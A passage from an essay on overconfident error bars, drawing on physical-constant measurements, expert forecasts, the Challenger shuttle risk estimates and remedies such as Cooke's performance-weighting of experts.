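A calibrated forecaster would get six or fewer hits in ten only 1.3% of the time, so Clara's record is hard to attribute to bad luck. The same forecaster would get seven or fewer 7% of the time and eight or fewer 26%.

Suppose a forecaster gives 90% error bars, and we call her overconfident only if a calibrated forecaster would do as badly less than 5% of the time. We also want an 80% chance of catching an overconfident forecaster. If her bars contain the truth only half the time, eight outcomes are enough. We need 25 if they contain it 70% of the time, about 80 if they contain it 80% of the time, and about 260 at 85%. An engineer who forecasts a few launches a year can therefore find out within a few years that her error bars are far too narrow, but it could take her decades to find out that they are slightly too narrow.

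These numbers assume that the misses are unrelated. According to *Escape from Zanzibar*, measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 converged on a value 17 kilometres per second below today's. When several measurements share a fault, counting them separately exaggerates the evidence, as does counting ten experts' forecasts of the same launch separately.

### Published measurements

Physical constants are a good test of stated error bars because later measurements are usually more precise and can stand in for the truth. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, a reprint of work from 1986) describes Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge. The measurement was off by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because Millikan had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Repeating the experiment with the same viscosity value would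 not have exposed the error.

Henrion and Fischhoff calculated a "surprise index" to see how common such errors were. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, define it as the share of new results more than 2.3 stated standard deviations from the old one. If the error bars are accurate and the errors follow a bell curve, the index should be about 2%. It was 7% for 306 estimates of particle properties. For seven other sets of measurements, with 14 to 40 estimates each, it ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

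In one case, measurements of a ratio between two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, clustered very tightly around 1. If the stated errors were right, there was only a 1 in 200 chance of such close agreement. *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* infers that the experimenters, who knew what they should find, had somehow steered their results towards it. Agreement among measurements is weaker evidence of accuracy when everyone knows the expected answer.

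A much larger study also found that error bars are usually too narrow. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, each measured at least five times. He compared the measurements of each quantity in pairs, dividing the difference between two results by their combined standard error. The table shows how often the difference exceeded two, three and five combined standard errors.

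| Kind of measurement | More than 2 | More than 3 | More than 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% |
| Expected from a bell curve | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |

In medicine, differences above two standard errors were about four times as common as they should have been, and differences above five were tens of thousands of times as common. To cover 95% of the differences, an error bar would have to reach 3.5 standard errors in medicine and 9.0 in the comparisons between laboratories, instead of 1.96.

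Nobody in those comparisons knew the expected value or the other laboratories' results, which may be one reason the results disagreed most. Physicists' results agree better when they are published close together in time, which suggests that expectations or shared methods make them more alike. Another possible reason is that the comparisons included commercial laboratories, whose work may vary more in quality. Bailey looked separately at six experienced national laboratories. Their measurements of physical standards, such as mass and length, had far fewer extreme disagreements, but their chemical analyses, such as the amount of mercury in salmon, had about as many as other laboratories' did. So even these experienced laboratories did not have good error bars for every subject.

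Some large errors come from causes that nobody has thought of. Physicists ran the LEP particle collider for years before discovering that electric current leaking from a local railway was disturbing its magnetic field. More data of the same kind can't remove an error like that, and the usual formula for a standard error leaves it out.

López-Corredoira (2024), in *Underestimation of Hubble constant error bars*, used past measurements of the Hubble constant, which describes how fast the universe is expanding, to assess a current dispute over its value. In 2019, two methods gave values 4.4 standard deviations apart. Of 163 values published between 1976 and 2019, 11.7% were more than three stated standard deviations from the weighted average, compared with the 0.27% expected from a bell curve. López-Corredoira argues that, given this record, a gap of 4.4 is no more surprising than a gap of 2.1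 would be with accurate error bars, and would arise by chance about one time in 28.

Whether this is right depends on which measurements are used as the reference class. Before about 2000, astronomers often estimated their errors without comparing independent methods, which later astronomers did. López-Corredoira replies that the earlier astronomers were just as sure of themselves, and that values from 2001 to 2019 still scatter too widely. The scatter in these later values suggests error bars about 1.5 times too small, compared with 1.9 times for the whole period. Dividing 4.4 by 1.5 gives 2.9, which would occur by chance about one time in 260 if the corrected errors follow a bell curve. Many of the values also share data, so even the full set of 163 provides fewer than 163 independent tests.

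Some error bars have held up well. *Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (Taylor and Cohen, 1990) compared the official 1986 values with newer results whose uncertainties were five to seven times smaller. The values had moved by less than two of the stated standard deviations.

In the social sciences, error bars can also fail because an effect differs from place to place. Schorfheide and You (2025), in *Uncertainty in Empirical Economics*, used data from 36 sites that repeated the same psychology experiments. In each of 132 groups of three estimates of the same effect, they used two sites' estimates to calculate an 80% interval for the third. When they assumed that the true effect was the same at all three sites, only 64% of the intervals contained the third site's estimate. Using five sites to predict a sixth raised this to 71% of 66 intervals. Accurate intervals would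 fall that far short of 80% about 9% of the time.

When they let the effects vary between sites, as in the hierarchical model of the coaching programmes, the figures rose to 80% and 88%. They also found intervals that were too narrow in studies of small loans and of "nudges", small changes meant to influence behaviour. The results can't show whether the original standard errors were too small or the effects really differed. Either way, someone predicting the next site needs a wider error bar.

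### People's own intervals

Intervals set by judgement often do worse. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that in typical experiments, 20–45% of true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%. Working in the field doesn't necessarily help. Merkle (2023) found that financial professionals' 90% intervals contained the outcome only 42% of the time.

Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern argue in *The case for overconfidence is overstated* that such results depend partly on how the question is asked. They cite an experiment in which people gave 80% intervals in two ways. The intervals contained the truth 39% of the time when people had to name the whole interval at once, and 57% of the time when they gave the lower and upper ends as separate answers. If people read their answers off one fixed set of beliefs, the two methods should agree.

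Dorst and Mandelkern suggest that people narrow their intervals to be informative. A guest who expects to arrive at about half past five doesn't say "between 5 and 8", even though that is more likely to be right. One reader replied that this may explain everyday intervals, but people don't widen their intervals to 90% even when researchers ask them to. The reader has a point, and even 57% is far below 80%. Dorst also doubts that any study has properly rewarded people for honest intervals. Paying them by the interval score would do that and would fairly test the objection.

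Weather forecasters are the best-known exception. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that forecasters' probabilities of rain and predictions of daily high and low temperatures are well calibrated, which they attribute to quick feedback on many similar cases. But doctors' estimates of their patients' chances of survival were also reasonably calibrated, even though doctors don't routinely express those chances as numbers.

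Financial professionals get plenty of feedback too, so feedback can't be enough. Merkle found that they do narrow their intervals after a hit and widen them after a miss, but their hit rate depends on the size of these adjustments. If a forecaster narrows an interval by 5% after each hit and widens it by 5% after each miss, the width settles where the hit rate is about 50%. To keep the hit rate at 90%, the forecaster has to widen the interval enough after each miss to undo the narrowing from nine hits. People who credit their hits to skill and blame their misses on bad luck, which Merkle considers a possible cause of overconfidence, will not widen their intervals nearly enough.

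### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew. On the 25th flight, on 28 January 1986, *Challenger* broke apart and all seven people aboard died. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, written for the commission that investigated the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that at the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

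The 24 flights could neither support nor refute the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. Laplace's rule gives a failure probability of 1/26, or 3.8%, and the exact 95% upper bound is 12%. A run of 24 successes has a probability of 0.79 if the risk is 1 in 100 and almost 1 if it is 1 in 100,000, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the managers' figure is less than 1.3 to 1.

Records of earlier rocket flights were more informative. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. That count included rockets on their first few flights, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not as low as 1 in 1,000.

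The main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. Taking this trend into account, he guessed that there would be at least one new kind of failure in the next 250,000 seconds. That is 500 missions' worth of running for one engine, so he estimated a failure rate of 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

Hot gas had eroded the O-ring seals on several of the successful flights, in one case to a third of the radius. A seal in a test had not failed until it was cut three times as deep, so officials said the seals had a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, and that nobody understood why the damage varied. Laplace's rule counts a flight with a damaged seal as a success, so an engineer who used only the rule would have missed the best available evidence of the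 risk.

The loss of *Challenger* was strong evidence against the managers. A record of 24 successes and one loss was about 790 times as probable at the engineers' risk of 1 in 100 as at the managers' 1 in 100,000. Someone who had given the engineers a 10% chance of being right and the managers 90% should have raised the engineers' chance to 99%. But the loss hardly helped to choose between the more realistic estimates, because the same record was only about twice as probable at 1 in 25 as at 1 in 100. A single miss is also weak evidence about an ordinary 90% error bar, which should miss one time in ten.

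By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the probability of two or more losses would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. The 95% confidence interval for the loss rate runs from roughly 0.2% to 5%, and NASA changed the boosters after *Challenger*, so the 135 flights were not all alike. We also can't tell from this one case how common such overconfidence is, because the case is famous for ending badly and other managers may have been just as overconfident about machines that never failed.

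### Remedies

Asking the question differently can reduce overconfidence. Asking for the two ends of an interval separately raised the hit rate from 39% to 57% in the experiment above. In 2004 Anders Winman, Patrik Hansson and Peter Juslin found that overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged how likely a given interval was to contain the answer, instead of producing one themselves. In 2010 Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge divided the whole range of possible answers into sections and asked people for the probability of each. This also reduced overconfidence, and people who had done it later gave better intervals when asked for them in the ordinary way.

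For launch (b), the engineer could ask an expert how likely it is that the success rate is below 40%, between 40% and 60%, and so on, and then work out the interval from the answers.

Training with feedback helps, but not enough. In the best-known early experiment, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that should miss the true value 2% of the time. Feedback cut the misses from around 40% to around 20%, which is still about ten times the intended rate.

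Forecasters can also widen their error bars by a factor taken from past errors, as reference class forecasting does for costs. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe nearly 400 forecasts of American energy use in 1990. The later forecasts were more accurate, but their ranges were also narrower, so the errors stayed equally large relative to the ranges, and the same widening factor would have suited all the forecasts. For energy and population forecasts, Hammitt and Shlyakhter put the chance of an error above two stated standard deviations at almost 50%, instead of the expected 5%.

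The psychologist Jon Baron is sceptical of such corrections. In *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), he calls overconfidence a psychological problem that no mathematical method will fix consistently, though he thinks some psychological methods might help a lot. A factor estimated from one group or one kind of question may indeed fail for another, and forecasters who know that someone will widen their ranges may state narrower ones.

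When several experts disagree, an analyst can give more weight to those who have done well on questions with known answers. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed the standard method. Each expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% point for the quantity of interest and for perhaps ten test questions whose answers only the analyst knows. If an expert is calibrated, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the 5% point, 45% between the 5% and 50% points, 45% between the 50% and 95% points, and 5% above the 95% point. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a calibrated expert would deviate from this pattern at least as much as the expert did. The analyst multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, and the product determines the expert's weight.

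Suppose the true answers to ten questions fall 0, 5, 4 and 1 in one expert's four sections, and 3, 2, 3 and 2 in another's. The experts' calibration scores are 0.68 and 0.014, respectively. Even if the second expert's ranges count as twice as informative, that expert gets only 4% of the weight. But ten questions is a small sample. If one of the three answers below the second expert's 5% point had landed in the next section up, that expert's score would have been 0.10 and the weight 23%.

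The main criticism of Cooke's early results was that the same questions were used to set the weights and to test them, which makes the method look better than it is. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke re-examined 33 studies. When they set and tested the weights on all the questions, performance weights did better than equal weights in 32 studies. When they set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights still did better in 26, as measured by a score that combines calibration with narrowness. But the advantage came from narrower ranges, and equal weights were better calibrated on new questions.

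That is a reason for an analyst who mainly fears overconfidence to keep equal weights, or at least to report both results. The test questions must also resemble the real one. An expert who knows the failure records of old rockets will do well on questions about them but may have no special insight into a new upper-stage engine.
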